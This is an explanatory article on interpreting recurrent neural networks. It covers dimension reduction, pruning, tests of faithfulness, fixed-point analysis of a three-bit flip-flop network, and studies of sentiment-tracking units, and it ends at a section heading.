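# Interpreting recurrent neural networks: dimension reduction, pruning and the validity of proposed explanations

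## Recurrent networks, and what an explanation of one must show

A recurrent neural network (RNN) is an artificial neural network that processes a sequence, such as the words of a sentence or the samples of a signal, one element at a time. At each step it combines the new element with its hidden state, a vector of numbers carried over from the previous step. The hidden state holds everything the network retains from earlier in the sequence. Engineers have built RNNs for language, speech and error-correcting codes, and neuroscientists use them as models of how groups of neurons compute.

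Training adjusts the weights of an RNN until its outputs are right, but it doesn't specify how the network should produce them, as Sussillo and Barak (2013) pointed out in *Opening the Black Box*. The result is often many thousands of numbers, none with an obvious meaning. Zhou, Devroye and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Deepcode, a learned feedback code*, say that understanding how a network works can help people trust it, learn its weaknesses and find ideas for new designs. Researchers usually begin by simplifying the network. They plot its activity in two or three dimensions, delete weights, or replace it with a simpler model. It is difficult to show that the simplified version still describes the original.

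### The update rule

Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, a survey of neural architectures, write the simple RNN as two equations. With the usual choice of nonlinearity they read:

$$h_t = \tanh(W_h h_{t-1} + W_x x_t + b), \qquad y_t = W_y h_t + b_y$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, and $h_t$ is the hidden state, a vector with $d$ entries, one for each hidden unit. The matrix $W_h$ holds the recurrent weights, which determine how the previous state $h_{t-1}$ influences the new one. $W_x$ holds the input weights, and $b$ is a constant offset, or bias. The tanh function maps each entry to a value between −1 and 1. The output layer computes $y_t$ as a weighted sum of the hidden units, with weights $W_y$, plus a bias $b_y$. The state changes from step to step, but the weights stay the same.

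A network with one hidden unit is small enough to run by hand. Let $W_x = 1$, $W_y = 2$, the recurrent weight be 0.5, and both biases and the initial state be zero. The input is a single pulse of 1 followed by zeros. After step 1, the state is tanh(1) = 0.762. After step 2, it is tanh(0.5 × 0.762 + 0) = 0.363, and the output is twice that.

| Step | Input | State, $W_h = 0.5$ | Output, $W_h = 0.5$ | State, $W_h = 2$ | Output, $W_h = 2$ |
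|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.762 | 1.52 | 0.762 | 1.52 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.363 | 0.73 | 0.909 | 1.82 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.180 | 0.36 | 0.949 | 1.90 |

With the weaker recurrent weight, the trace of the pulse roughly halves at each step and soon disappears. With the stronger one, the state climbs towards 0.958 and stays there. This value is a fixed point, a hidden state that the update leaves unchanged while the input is constant. A first pulse of −1 would send the state to −0.958 instead. The unit therefore stores one bit, and a single weight is enough to explain why, but nobody can explain a network of several hundred units by inspecting its weights.

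Plain RNNs are hard to train on long sequences, because the error signal that adjusts the weights has to travel backwards through every step, and on the way it tends to vanish or explode. Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) ease this with a second vector, the cell state $c_t$, and with gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh at each step:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

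The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old cell state is kept, the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the candidate $\tilde{c}_t$ is added, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the cell state passes into the hidden state. When the forget gate is close to 1, the cell state and the error signal pass through almost undiminished. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) merges the cell state into the hidden state and has two gates, reset and update.

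### Three things called dimension reduction

Most explanations of RNNs rest on a claim that the network is simpler than it looks. This simplification is usually called "dimension reduction", a term that covers three different operations.

One way to study a recurrent network is to record its hidden state at every step and project these vectors onto the few directions in which they vary most. The standard tool is principal component analysis (PCA). Jolliffe and Cadima (2016) show in *Principal component analysis* that the variance of the data along a unit vector $a$ is $a^\top S a$, where $S$ is the covariance matrix, and that maximising it gives $Sa = \lambda a$. The principal components therefore lie along the eigenvectors of $S$, and each eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the variance along its direction. The share of variance that a component explains is $\lambda$ divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues.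 Jolliffe and Cadima call 70% of the total variance a common, if subjective, cut-off for deciding how many components to keep. PCA does not change the network, but its results depend on the recordings, so different inputs can yield different components.

Reducing the equations, by contrast, changes the update rule. One can use a singular value decomposition to write $W_h$ as a sum of rank-one matrices, ordered from strongest to weakest, and keep only the first $k$ of these modes. The network still has $d$ hidden units, but only $k$ weighted combinations of them affect the next step.

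Dimension reduction can also mean retraining a network with fewer hidden units. Zhou and colleagues use "dimension" this way, to mean the number of hidden states. Retraining produces a new network with new weights, which may not work like the old one.

These operations can give different estimates of how simple a network is. Hawes and Nolan (2026), in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, trained RNN-based agents to move along a track and stop in a reward zone. On half of the trials no signal marked the zone, so the agent had to work out its location by adding up its speed over time. Two principal components were enough to decode the agent's location, but the agent needed 15 to collect more than 99% of the rewards. When the recurrent weight matrix was reduced instead, the agent collected more than 75% of the rewards with five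 modes but needed at least 224 to collect more than 99%. Calling this network low-dimensional would therefore describe its location signal correctly, but not the wiring that makes its behaviour accurate.

Pruning means setting chosen weights or units to zero and checking what the network can still do. The simplest method is to zero the weights with the smallest absolute values, measure performance, and repeat until performance collapses. This is convenient, but a weight's size is a poor guide to its effect. A weight of 0.1 on an input that varies by 10 moves a unit as much as a weight of 1 on an input that varies by 1. Small contributions can also add up. In the track-running agent, the connections from the weaker modes to the two strongest were small and scattered, yet when Hawes and Nolan removed them, rewards on the unmarked trials quickly fell to zero. They removed connections between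 modes rather than individual weights, so the result suggests a risk of size-based pruning but doesn't test it directly. Even successful pruning shows only which parts the network can do without, and the intact network may still use those parts.

### How a projection can keep 99% of the variance and lose the output

Suppose the hidden state $h$, measured from its mean, varies along two perpendicular, uncorrelated directions, with variance 99 along $a_1$ and variance 1 along $a_2$. Suppose also that the output weights point along $a_2$, so that $y = a_2^\top h$. PCA ranks $a_1$ first, with 99/(99 + 1) = 99% of the variance, and a researcher using any ordinary cut-off would keep only that component. The simplified state is then $\hat{h} = (a_1^\top h)\,a_1$. Because the directions are perpendicular, the output computed from it is $a_2^\top \hat{h} = 0$ at every step, so all the variation in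 the output is lost.

In general, for a linear output with weights $w$, component $k$ contributes $(w^\top a_k)^2 \lambda_k$ to the variance of the output. PCA ranks components by $\lambda_k$ alone. It does not use the output weights, so its ranking leaves out the factor $(w^\top a_k)^2$.

Trained networks come close to this extreme. Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2023), in *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, trained two RNNs to produce a signal that rotates clockwise or anticlockwise on command. One network started with small output weights and the other with large ones. In the network with small output weights, two principal components reconstructed the output with an R² of 0.99 (1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than guessing the mean). In the network with large output weights, two components gave an R² of 0.005, and a good fit took eight. This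 difference was barely visible in the variance, 90% of which lay in four dimensions in one network and five in the other.

A plot of the two leading components would have been misleading for the second network, because it shows the state turning the same way for both commands while the output turns in opposite directions. The output has to have a certain size, and stability keeps the network's activity from being small. If the output weights are large, the activity must therefore be nearly perpendicular to them, or the output would be too large. Schuessler and colleagues add that standard training software starts networks with large output weights by default, so this is not a rare case.

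The leading components still matter, because they carried the network's rhythm while smaller ones carried the answer. When the same researchers pushed the network's state along its leading components, the rotation shifted permanently. A push along the output weights caused a large but temporary disturbance.

A component can also matter without feeding the output directly. In Hawes and Nolan's agent, the sixth component held 4.1% of the variance, but clamping it (holding the activity along that direction at a fixed value) cut performance on the unmarked trials by 93%. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) reports similar evidence from language models. Nudging one model's internal state along its eight highest-variance directions moved the output only a fifth as much as nudging it along random ones. In other models in that study, however, the high-variance directions and the useful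 ones roughly coincided. A researcher therefore cannot tell from PCA alone whether variance is a good guide to function in a given network.

### Faithfulness, and five tests for it

A picture of two clean components is persuasive whether or not the network works that way. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. An explanation can have either without the other. For example, if an extra component learns from human-written examples to put a model's decisions into words, its explanations will tend to sound right, but nothing ensures that they describe what the model did.

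According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers can assess an explanation's faithfulness only through proxies, which rest on different assumptions, and the verdict can change with the task and the model. Researchers can inspect every weight and hidden state of an RNN, but they lack a way to establish that a short description of those numbers is the right one. Five tests help: whether the explanation matches the network's outputs, whether it still does so on unfamiliar inputs, whether it predicts the effects of causal interventions, whether it excludes rival explanations, and whether it concerns the original network rather than a retrained replacement.

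An explanation of a recurrent network should at least reproduce the network's outputs. This should be checked input by input, because two models with similar overall accuracy can still disagree on many inputs. For example, two binary classifiers that are each right 90% of the time disagree on 20% of inputs if they never make mistakes on the same ones.

An explanation may match a network perfectly on the inputs tested and still fail on others. For the one-unit network with a recurrent weight of 2, the explanation "the output gives the sign of the latest pulse" is correct for any sequence with a single pulse. But if a pulse of −1 arrives after the state has settled at 0.958, the new state is tanh(2 × 0.958 − 1), about 0.72, and it then drifts back up to 0.958. The network stores the sign of the first pulse, which single-pulse sequences cannot distinguish from the sign of the latest.

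Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, found the same kind of failure in Transformers, which use attention instead of recurrence. They trained small models to match up to 20 types of bracket, then compressed the vectors that determine where the models attend. With four dimensions, the compressed models reproduced nearly all of the originals' predictions on familiar bracket patterns. On unfamiliar patterns, their predictions differed considerably from those of the originals, which remained almost perfect. But a version with all-or-nothing attention slightly outperformed the original on brackets nested more deeply than in training, so a simplified model can make the original look either worse or better than it is. Recurrent networks have this problem too, since the agent that needed 15 components at familiar speeds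 needed more than 35 at new ones.

A causal intervention changes a unit, a direction or a weight to test whether the output changes as it should if the explanation is right. Interventions are necessary because activity can track a variable without helping to compute it. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) gives a simple example, in which a neuron's activity is $f(m_i \kappa)$, where $\kappa$ is the quantity the network is computing. The neuron looks perfectly tuned to $\kappa$, but its weight $n_i$ in the computation of $\kappa$ is zero. Someone with only recordings would conclude that the neuron helps compute $\kappa$, but disturbing it would leave $\kappa$ unchanged.

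Hawes and Nolan's main experiment is the right kind of test. If the agent uses the first two components to track its location, then fixing them at the values for some location should make it act as though it were there. The agent never stopped when the components were fixed at values for places far from the reward zone, and it stopped everywhere on the track when they were fixed at values for the zone itself or just before it. This is much better evidence than a plot of the two components, because the prediction could have failed.

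Interventions can also push a network into states it never normally enters, and then almost anything may break. Hawes and Nolan checked for this and found that the clamped activity stayed within its usual range. Makelov and colleagues claimed in 2023 that interventions on a chosen subspace of a model's activity can produce "interpretability illusions". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied, in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, that even intuitive and desirable explanations count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition, and that the cases seen in practice came from the way they trained and evaluated. Neither side gives a reason to abandon interventions, but a single successful intervention should not settle whether an explanation is correct.

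Researchers can easily skip the test of excluding rival explanations, more easily than any other test, because an explanation that fits already seems complete. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) lists the lack of concrete, falsifiable hypotheses among the main obstacles in the field, along with the "seductive allure" of visualization. The problem is more serious for RNNs when there are more ways to solve a task. Al Mubasher and Awad report that networks trained on the same task converge to equivalent arrangements of fixed points, which would leave few rivals to exclude. But Schuessler and colleagues found that only their networks with small output weights resembled one another. Those with large output weights solved the rotation task with visibly different dynamics, and how much the solutions varied also depended on the task. It therefore seems safer to check for convergence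 in each case than to assume it. An experiment is useful when two explanations predict different results for it, as they did for the second pulse in the one-unit network.

All of this can succeed for a model other than the one in question. Reversing the signs of $W_x$ and $W_y$ in the one-unit network leaves the output unchanged for every input but negates the hidden state, so "The unit is positive after a positive pulse" becomes false. That difference is trivial, but a network retrained from scratch can differ from its predecessor in more than signs. The simplified account of Deepcode, an error-correcting code learned by a pair of networks, starts from such a retrained model. Retraining with fewer units shows that fewer units suffice for the task, but evidence that the larger network does the task in the same way has to come from the larger network.

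## A network that stores three bits, explained by its fixed points

Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units, far too many to understand by inspection, on a memory task with obvious logic. The network has three inputs and three outputs. Each input is usually zero but occasionally carries a brief pulse of +1 or −1. Each output must show the sign of the latest pulse on its own input and ignore the other two inputs. A circuit that stores one bit this way is a flip-flop, so the task is usually called the three-bit flip-flop. Three bits give 2³ = 8 possible memories. Sussillo and Barak wanted to know how the network holds a memory between pulses and how a pulse replaces one memory with another.

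They proposed explaining the network by its fixed points and by how its state moves near them. They analyzed the network without removing weights or retraining it, so their results describe the original network.

### Searching for states that do not move

Let $F(h, x)$ be the update rule for hidden state $h$ and input $x$, so that $F(h, x) = h$ at a fixed point. For any other state, the following quantity measures how far the update moves it:

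$$q(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert F(h, x) - h \rVert^2$$

Sussillo and Barak worked in continuous time, where $q$ is half the squared speed of the state. For a network that updates in steps, the procedure is:

1. Hold the input constant. For the flip-flop it is zero, because the aim is to see what the network does between pulses.
2. Run the network on typical inputs and pick many of the states it passes through as starting points.
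3. From each starting point, use a numerical optimiser to change $h$ (not the weights) so that $q$ falls.
4. Keep the states where $q$ reaches zero to within numerical precision, which are fixed points. Also keep states with a small positive $q$. These are slow points, where the state drifts too little to matter over the length of the task.
5. Approximate the update near each point by a linear one, and read from its eigenvalues whether the point attracts or repels nearby states.

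Running the network finds only the fixed points that attract the state, and running it backwards finds only those that repel it in every direction. Neither finds saddle points, which attract the state from some directions and repel it in others. The search needs many starting points because it can stall in a dip where $q$ is small but not zero. Sussillo and Barak call such a dip a ghost, and it can still shape the computation by funnelling many trajectories into one path. Even many starting points don't guarantee that the search will find every fixed point.

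The linear approximation in the last step uses the Jacobian $J$, the matrix of slopes $\partial F_i / \partial h_j$ at the fixed point $h^*$:

$$h_t - h^* \approx J\,(h_{t-1} - h^*)$$

Along an eigenvector of $J$, each step multiplies the displacement by the eigenvalue $\lambda$. The displacement shrinks if $|\lambda| < 1$ and grows if $|\lambda| > 1$. If $\lambda$ is close to 1, the displacement lasts for many steps. Complex eigenvalues also make the state rotate. A fixed point is stable if every eigenvalue has an absolute value below 1, and a saddle if some have absolute values below 1 and others above.

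### One unit, worked by hand

The one-unit network with a recurrent weight of 2 is small enough to analyse on paper. Without input, its update is $F(h) = \tanh(2h)$, which has fixed points at −0.958, 0 and 0.958. The Jacobian is the slope of $F$, which equals $2(1 - h^{*2})$ at a fixed point. At ±0.958 the slope is 0.17, so a displacement of 0.01 shrinks to about 0.0017 in one step, and both points are stable. At 0 the slope is 2, so a small displacement roughly doubles in one step.

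The network settles at 0 only if it starts exactly there, but the search finds this point easily. From 0.3, the network climbs to 0.958, while an optimiser moves down to 0 because $q$ peaks at 0.44 and slopes down to zero on both sides.

The unstable point is the border between the two memories. A pulse of −1 failed to erase an earlier pulse of +1 in this network because the state stayed on the positive side of zero. A pulse would have to be larger than 2 × 0.958 = 1.92 to cross the border. Tripling the input weight lowers this threshold to 0.64, and the unit then works as a one-bit flip-flop.

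Three such units side by side solve the three-bit task. Each has three fixed points, so the combined network has 3³ = 27. Eight are stable and lie at the corners of a cube. Twelve have one unstable direction and lie on the cube's edges, six have two and lie on its faces, and the one in the centre has three. This handmade network is a useful comparison for the trained one.

### Eight memories and the saddles between them

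Sussillo and Barak ran their network through every transition between memories and picked 600 of the resulting states as starting points for a fixed-point search. They found 26 distinct fixed points. Eight are stable, one for each memory. Two have four unstable directions each and no obvious use. The other 16 are saddles, each with one unstable direction and 999 stable ones.

These counts differ from those of the handmade network, where no point has more than three unstable directions and each edge has exactly one saddle. In the trained network, some pairs of memories have several saddles between them. Training therefore produced a related arrangement, but not three separate one-bit memories.

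A saddle of this kind can act as a switch. Its many stable directions draw the state in from a large region, and the state then leaves along the unstable direction towards one of two memories. If the network uses the saddle to change a bit, a pulse that is slightly too weak should bring the state close to the saddle, and the state should then return to the memory where it started.

Sussillo and Barak tested this on the transition from (−1, −1, −1) to (1, −1, −1) by increasing the pulse size in small steps from 0 to 1. As the pulse grew, the state passed closer to the saddle, until it crossed over and settled in the new memory. The handmade unit likewise returns to its old memory after a pulse of 0.6 and switches after a pulse of 0.7. The experiment is a causal intervention that could have contradicted the explanation, because the state might have switched far from any saddle. However, it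 covers only one of the 24 single-bit transitions.

### What the cube in the plot shows

Sussillo and Barak plotted the fixed points and trajectories along the first three principal components, where the memories form the corners of a cube with saddles between them. The plot makes the result easy to grasp, but the result doesn't depend on PCA. They searched for the fixed points and computed the eigenvalues in all 1,000 dimensions. The plot also omits part of the mechanism, because the pulses push the state in directions outside the first three components. For the pulse experiment, they therefore plotted the third component against the direction of the input.

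The projection alone doesn't show whether a state nudged away from a corner would return to it. The cube is also unsurprising. Qian and Pehlevan (2025) point out in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* that any network that solves the task must trace a cube along its output directions, because the eight target outputs are themselves the corners of a cube.

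They also built networks that trace the cube by other means. They trained a standard network as a reference, then trained a second one on the same task with a penalty whenever its activity could linearly predict the reference network's activity. The penalty excluded the output directions, where any two successful networks have to agree. They required a third network to differ from both.

The reference network had the usual cube of stable points with saddles between them. The second network had no fixed point that stabilised any of the eight outputs, and its state oscillated around unstable points. The third had an unstable fixed point at each corner. The second and third networks still produced a slightly imperfect cube along their output directions, but not along their leading principal components. A cube along the output directions is therefore no evidence for stable memories. A cube in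 the leading components is a better hint, but showing that the memories are stable requires checking the eigenvalues.

### When the linear approximation can be trusted

The Hartman-Grobman theorem supports this method mathematically for hyperbolic fixed points. In a network that updates in steps, a fixed point is hyperbolic if no eigenvalue has an absolute value of exactly 1. Near such a point, the nonlinear system moves in qualitatively the same way as its linear approximation, so a saddle in the approximation is also a saddle in the network. The theorem does not specify how near the state must be to the point. Sussillo and Barak therefore add a practical condition, that the linear term of the expansion should outweigh the quadratic one. This condition held in a 200-unit network that they trained to produce sine waves at 51 frequencies. Although the state circled far from the fixed points,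 the linear term was still at least twice the quadratic one, and the eigenvalues predicted the frequencies well.

The theorem does not apply at non-hyperbolic points. If the one-unit network has a recurrent weight of 1, its slope at 0 is exactly 1, so the linear approximation predicts that the unit will hold any small value forever. But $\tanh(h)$ is about $h - h^3/3$, so the value shrinks toward 0. A state of 0.5 falls to about 0.12 after 100 steps. This matters because a network that stores a continuous quantity needs an eigenvalue close to 1, as in the line attractors found in text classifiers. *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (Smith, Linderman and Sussillo, 2021) acknowledges this gap in the theory but says that it has not seemed to be a major problem in practice.

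A network that Sussillo and Barak trained to output the average of its last two pulses gives some support to this view. It stored the two continuous values on a two-dimensional sheet of slow points with only two true fixed points. The state drifted visibly along the sheet over 1,000 seconds, but a normal trial lasted about 30. When the researchers replaced the network with a succession of linear approximations, one for each nearby slow point, the approximations were much more accurate at storing a new pulse (mean squared error 0.0067) than at moving the previous pulse into the older slot (0.074).

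Smith and colleagues identify two further problems. One is choosing the expansion point, the fixed point around which to linearise. The search for fixed points doesn't determine which one to use for a given state, so researchers usually take the nearest. In the one-unit network with a weight of 2, the state 0.45 is closer to 0 than to 0.958. Linearising around 0 predicts a next state of 0.90, and linearising around 0.958 predicts 0.87. The true value is 0.72, so both predictions are poor, and the nearer point gives the worse one.

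Errors also accumulate. Starting from 0.1, the linear approximation around 0 doubles the state at each step and reaches 3.2 after five steps, while the real network reaches 0.94. Switching to another expansion point on the way would help, but Smith and colleagues found that linear simulations of trained networks still drifted far from the originals. They had to predict one step at a time instead, starting each prediction from the network's true state. This test is lenient because it corrects the model's mistakes at every step.

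Eigenvalues also describe where a displacement ends up, not how it gets there. Take

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 5 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both eigenvalues are 0.5, so the fixed point is stable. Yet a displacement of (0, 1) becomes (5, 0.5) after one step, about five times as long, before it dies away. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026) describes stable fixed points that amplify displacements in this way in the Continuous Thought Machine, a recurrent model that the study used to classify images. Untrained versions of the model also had attracting fixed points, so a stable point may be a product of the architecture. Comparing the trained network with an untrained one is an easy way to check. A fixed point can also exist but explain little, as in one network trained to imitate a state machine.

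### Training a linear model alongside the network

Smith and colleagues responded to the problems of expansion points and accumulating error by training the linear approximation together with the RNN. Their model, the Jacobian switching linear dynamical system (JSLDS), has its own state $a_t$ and chooses a new expansion point $e_t$ at every step:

$$e_t = E(a_{t-1}), \qquad a_t = e_t + J_h(e_t)\,(a_{t-1} - e_t) + J_x(e_t)\,(x_t - x^*)$$

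Here $E$ is a small two-layer network that maps the current state to an expansion point. The matrices $J_h$ and $J_x$ hold the partial derivatives of the RNN's update with respect to its state and its input, and $x^*$ is a reference input, usually zero. The linear model adds no weights except those in $E$, because the derivatives come from the RNN.

The training loss has four terms. The first two penalise the RNN's and the linear model's errors on the task. The third, $\lVert e_t - F(e_t, x^*)\rVert^2$, pushes the expansion points towards fixed points of the RNN, and the fourth, $\lVert a_t - h_t\rVert^2$, keeps the two models' states close together. After training, the linear model can run on its own for a whole trial.

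On a version of the three-bit task with a 100-unit GRU, it did so with much less error than the standard method made when predicting single steps. Smith and colleagues could also explain why this network responds to some pulses and not others. At each of the eight memories, they measured how strongly the six possible pulses (two on each of three channels) acted on the directions that the network retains from step to step. Essentially only the three pulses that would flip a bit had any effect.

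However, joint training changed the network it was supposed to explain. A GRU trained in the ordinary way had stable points at the corners and saddles between them. The jointly trained GRU had eight marginally stable points, most with two or three eigenvalues within 0.025 of 1, and more marginally stable points where the saddles had been. The same happened when Smith and colleagues started joint training from the weights of an ordinary trained GRU. The linear model therefore describes the jointly trained network well but the original poorly. The jointly trained network also relies on nearly non-hyperbolic points, where the Hartman-Grobman theorem gives the least support for a linear approximation.

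The change doesn't always occur. On a task that required adding up one of two noisy inputs, the jointly trained network had much the same fixed points as an ordinary one. Researchers would have to make this comparison each time they used a JSLDS to explain an existing network. The method seems better suited to building a network that is easy to analyse, or to checking whether switching between linear approximations can describe a solution.

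### Whether other networks find the same solution

Sussillo and Barak analysed one flip-flop network, whereas Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained 2,880 for *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*. They combined four architectures (the plain RNN, the GRU, the LSTM and a network with a single update gate) with two activation functions, three sizes and four strengths of penalty on large weights. They trained each of the 96 resulting configurations from 30 random starts. They did the same for a sine-wave task and for the task of adding up one of two noisy inputs.

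To compare the networks' geometry, they kept the principal components that held about 95% of each network's variance and found the linear combinations of two networks' activity that correlated best. They defined the distance between the networks as one minus the average correlation. To compare topology, they drew a graph with a node for each fixed point. They started the network 100 times from just beside each point, recorded how often it reached each fixed point, and used these frequencies as the weights of the graph's edges. This measure ignores the shape of the trajectories.

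On the three-bit task, every architecture traced a rough cube, but the geometry differed systematically with the architecture and the activation function. The graphs of fixed points were very similar throughout. Someone who compared only geometry would miss this similarity and could easily conclude that an LSTM and a plain RNN solve the task differently. Geometry can also make dissimilar networks look alike. On the task with two noisy inputs, a trained tanh network correlated more strongly with untrained networks than with a trained network that used another activation function.

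The claim of universality has limits. The graph comparison requires equal numbers of fixed points, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues discarded every network that did not have the most common number. This removed fewer than 10% of the networks, but these were the most likely to have a different topology. On the task with two noisy inputs, the arrangement of fixed points also varied with the activation function.

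Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, asked how much networks differ and what makes them differ more. They trained 3,400 plain RNNs on four tasks, including flip-flops with varying numbers of bits, and compared networks that had reached similar accuracy. For behaviour, they doubled the length of the trials, or of the delay in one task, and measured the spread of the errors. For weights, they took the distance between two recurrent matrices after renumbering the units for the best match. For dynamics, they used Dynamical Similarity Analysis (DSA), which fits a matrix $A$ to each network's activity to predict its next step and then computes

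$$d(A_1, A_2) = \min_C \lVert A_1 - C A_2 C^{-1} \rVert$$

where $C$ ranges over rotations and reflections. The table shows how the differences between networks changed as each factor increased.

| Factor | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task complexity | Less varied | More varied | Less varied |
| Feature learning | Less varied | More varied | More varied |
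| Network size | Less varied | Less varied | Less varied |
| Penalties favouring sparse or low-rank weights | Less varied | Less varied | Less varied |

Feature learning is the degree to which training reshapes the network's activity instead of relying on patterns already present at random initialisation. Stronger feature learning made the networks' dynamics more alike but their behaviour on longer trials less alike, so two networks with similar dynamics on familiar inputs can fail differently on unfamiliar ones. Huang and Rajan (2026), in a summary with the same title as the study, suggest that networks with stronger feature learning overfit the training task.

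These results do not contradict the 2019 study, because a DSA distance above zero does not mean that two networks have different fixed points. The measure is also open to dispute. Doubling the scale of one axis turns

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 1 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{into}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 2 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The two matrices describe the same system in different units, but no rotation or reflection converts one into the other, so DSA counts them as different. *Beyond DSA* (2026) instead proposes comparing systems through candidate conjugacies, where a conjugacy is a relabelling of the states that turns one system's motion into the other's.

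In other studies, networks with identical training settings reached qualitatively different solutions. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports this on several tasks. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports it for networks trained to switch between rhythms, and recommends checking any proposed mechanism across several training runs.

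The three-bit flip-flop is one of the tasks on which standard training produces more uniform solutions. Qian and Pehlevan trained 40 standard networks per task, from ten random starts at each of four initial weight scales, and on the flip-flop each network's activity perfectly predicted that of the others. Yet their penalised networks solved the task without stable memories, so standard training favours the cube of fixed points though the task does not require it. When the inputs were very noisy, the third network in their series moderately outperformed all the standard ones, so the alternatives differ in substance from the usual solution.

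## Sentiment classifiers, explained by one unit or by one line

The three-bit flip-flop is a convenient test because we know in advance what the network has to store. This is less clear for a network that classifies reviews, whose hidden state has to carry evidence about whether the whole text is favourable through to the end. Researchers have proposed either that a single unit tracks the sentiment of the text or that the hidden state moves along a line involving many units, in which case no individual unit has to be interpretable on its own.

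### Cells that follow quotations and line length

Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained networks to predict the next character of *War and Peace* or of the Linux kernel's source code. They coloured the text by the value of one LSTM cell (one entry of the cell state) at a time. One cell's value was high at the start of each line and fell slowly until the next line break. Another cell switched on inside quotation marks. In the source code, some cells responded to comments or to the condition of an "if" statement, and one grew stronger with the depth of indentation.

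The quotation cell stayed on for about 230 characters in one passage, although training sent error signals back through only 100 steps. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that such cells learn from shorter passages and then generalise to longer ones. Without new input, a cell needs a forget gate of about 0.997 to keep half its value over 230 characters. They found some forget gates that were almost always above 0.9, which is at least consistent with this requirement.

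The LSTM also predicted line breaks in *War and Peace*, which come roughly every 70 characters, much better than a model that saw only the previous 20 characters. The network must therefore track line length somehow, but not necessarily with the cell in the picture. To show that it uses this cell, one would have to hold the cell at a fixed value and check whether the network's line-break predictions get worse.

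Most cells had no such interpretation. In a blog post from the same year, Karpathy estimated that about 5% did, which would be about 26 cells in a layer of 512. He didn't explain how he counted them, so the figure is only an impression. He also called his conclusions from such pictures "slightly hand-wavy", because the hidden state is large and mostly distributed over many units.

### The sentiment neuron

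The best-known readable unit came from a network trained without sentiment labels. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a variant of the LSTM with 4,096 units to predict the next byte in 82 million Amazon reviews. They then ran labelled reviews through the trained network and fitted a linear classifier to the 4,096 cell-state values at the end of each review. One unit stood out, and its final values on IMDB movie reviews formed two separate humps, one for favourable reviews and one for unfavourable ones.

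A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30% of the IMDB test reviews correctly, while a classifier with all 4,096 units reached 92.88%. Radford and colleagues concluded from the small gap that almost everything the model retained about sentiment was in the one unit. (Their record score of 91.8% on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of single sentences from movie reviews, used all the units.)

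They also fixed the unit at +1 or −1 while the network generated text. The output was praise at +1 and mostly complaints at −1, though one of the −1 samples opened with "Great little item". They printed samples but did not measure how often the text's sentiment matched the setting.

The difference of 0.58 points does not fully support the conclusion about information, because it measures only what the other units add once the sentiment unit is known. Units that duplicate its information would add nothing but could still replace it. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, checked this by retraining the classifier without the sentiment unit, using Radford and colleagues' network and their own split of the data. The table gives the percentage of texts classified correctly. The Rotten Tomatoes set contains short movie reviews.

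| Dataset | All units | Sentiment unit removed | Sentiment unit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 91.76 | 91.87 | 88.52 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 87.52 | 86.96 | 84.52 |
| Amazon customer reviews | 91.38 | 90.72 | 88.33 |
| IMDB | 92.28 | 91.77 | 91.46 |

On all four datasets, the classifier did better with all the units except the sentiment unit than with the sentiment unit alone. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on the Treebank, each using 100 randomly chosen units, and most of them did better than the classifier that used only the sentiment unit.

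The average of many units can predict sentiment accurately even when each unit alone predicts it poorly. Suppose the sentiment $s$ is +1 or −1, and each unit equals $0.2s$ plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The sign of one unit is right 58% of the time, which is too low to call it a sentiment neuron. The average of 100 units has the same signal and a tenth of the noise, so its sign is right 98% of the time.

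Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit from the classifier only after the language model had read the whole text with the unit in place, so sentiment information could already have passed from it to other units. Their result shows that the final state holds plenty of sentiment information in other units, which refutes the claim that one unit holds almost all of it. It doesn't show how well the language model would work without the unit.

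Donnelly and Roegiest retrained the model and found a similar unit with its sign reversed, so the unit is not specific to one training run. But their last experiment suggests that the final state represents a whole text poorly. When they added the word "Wonderful" to the end of each Treebank sentence, the accuracy of the classifier with all units fell from 91.76% to 52.17%. On the much longer IMDB reviews, adding one word had little effect, but adding ten reduced accuracy to 50.30%. A classifier that used the average state over the whole text stayed at about 89% in both cases. Radford and colleagues describe their unit as an estimate of the *local* sentiment of a review, so judging the whole review requires adding up evidence from across the text.

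### A line of nearly fixed points

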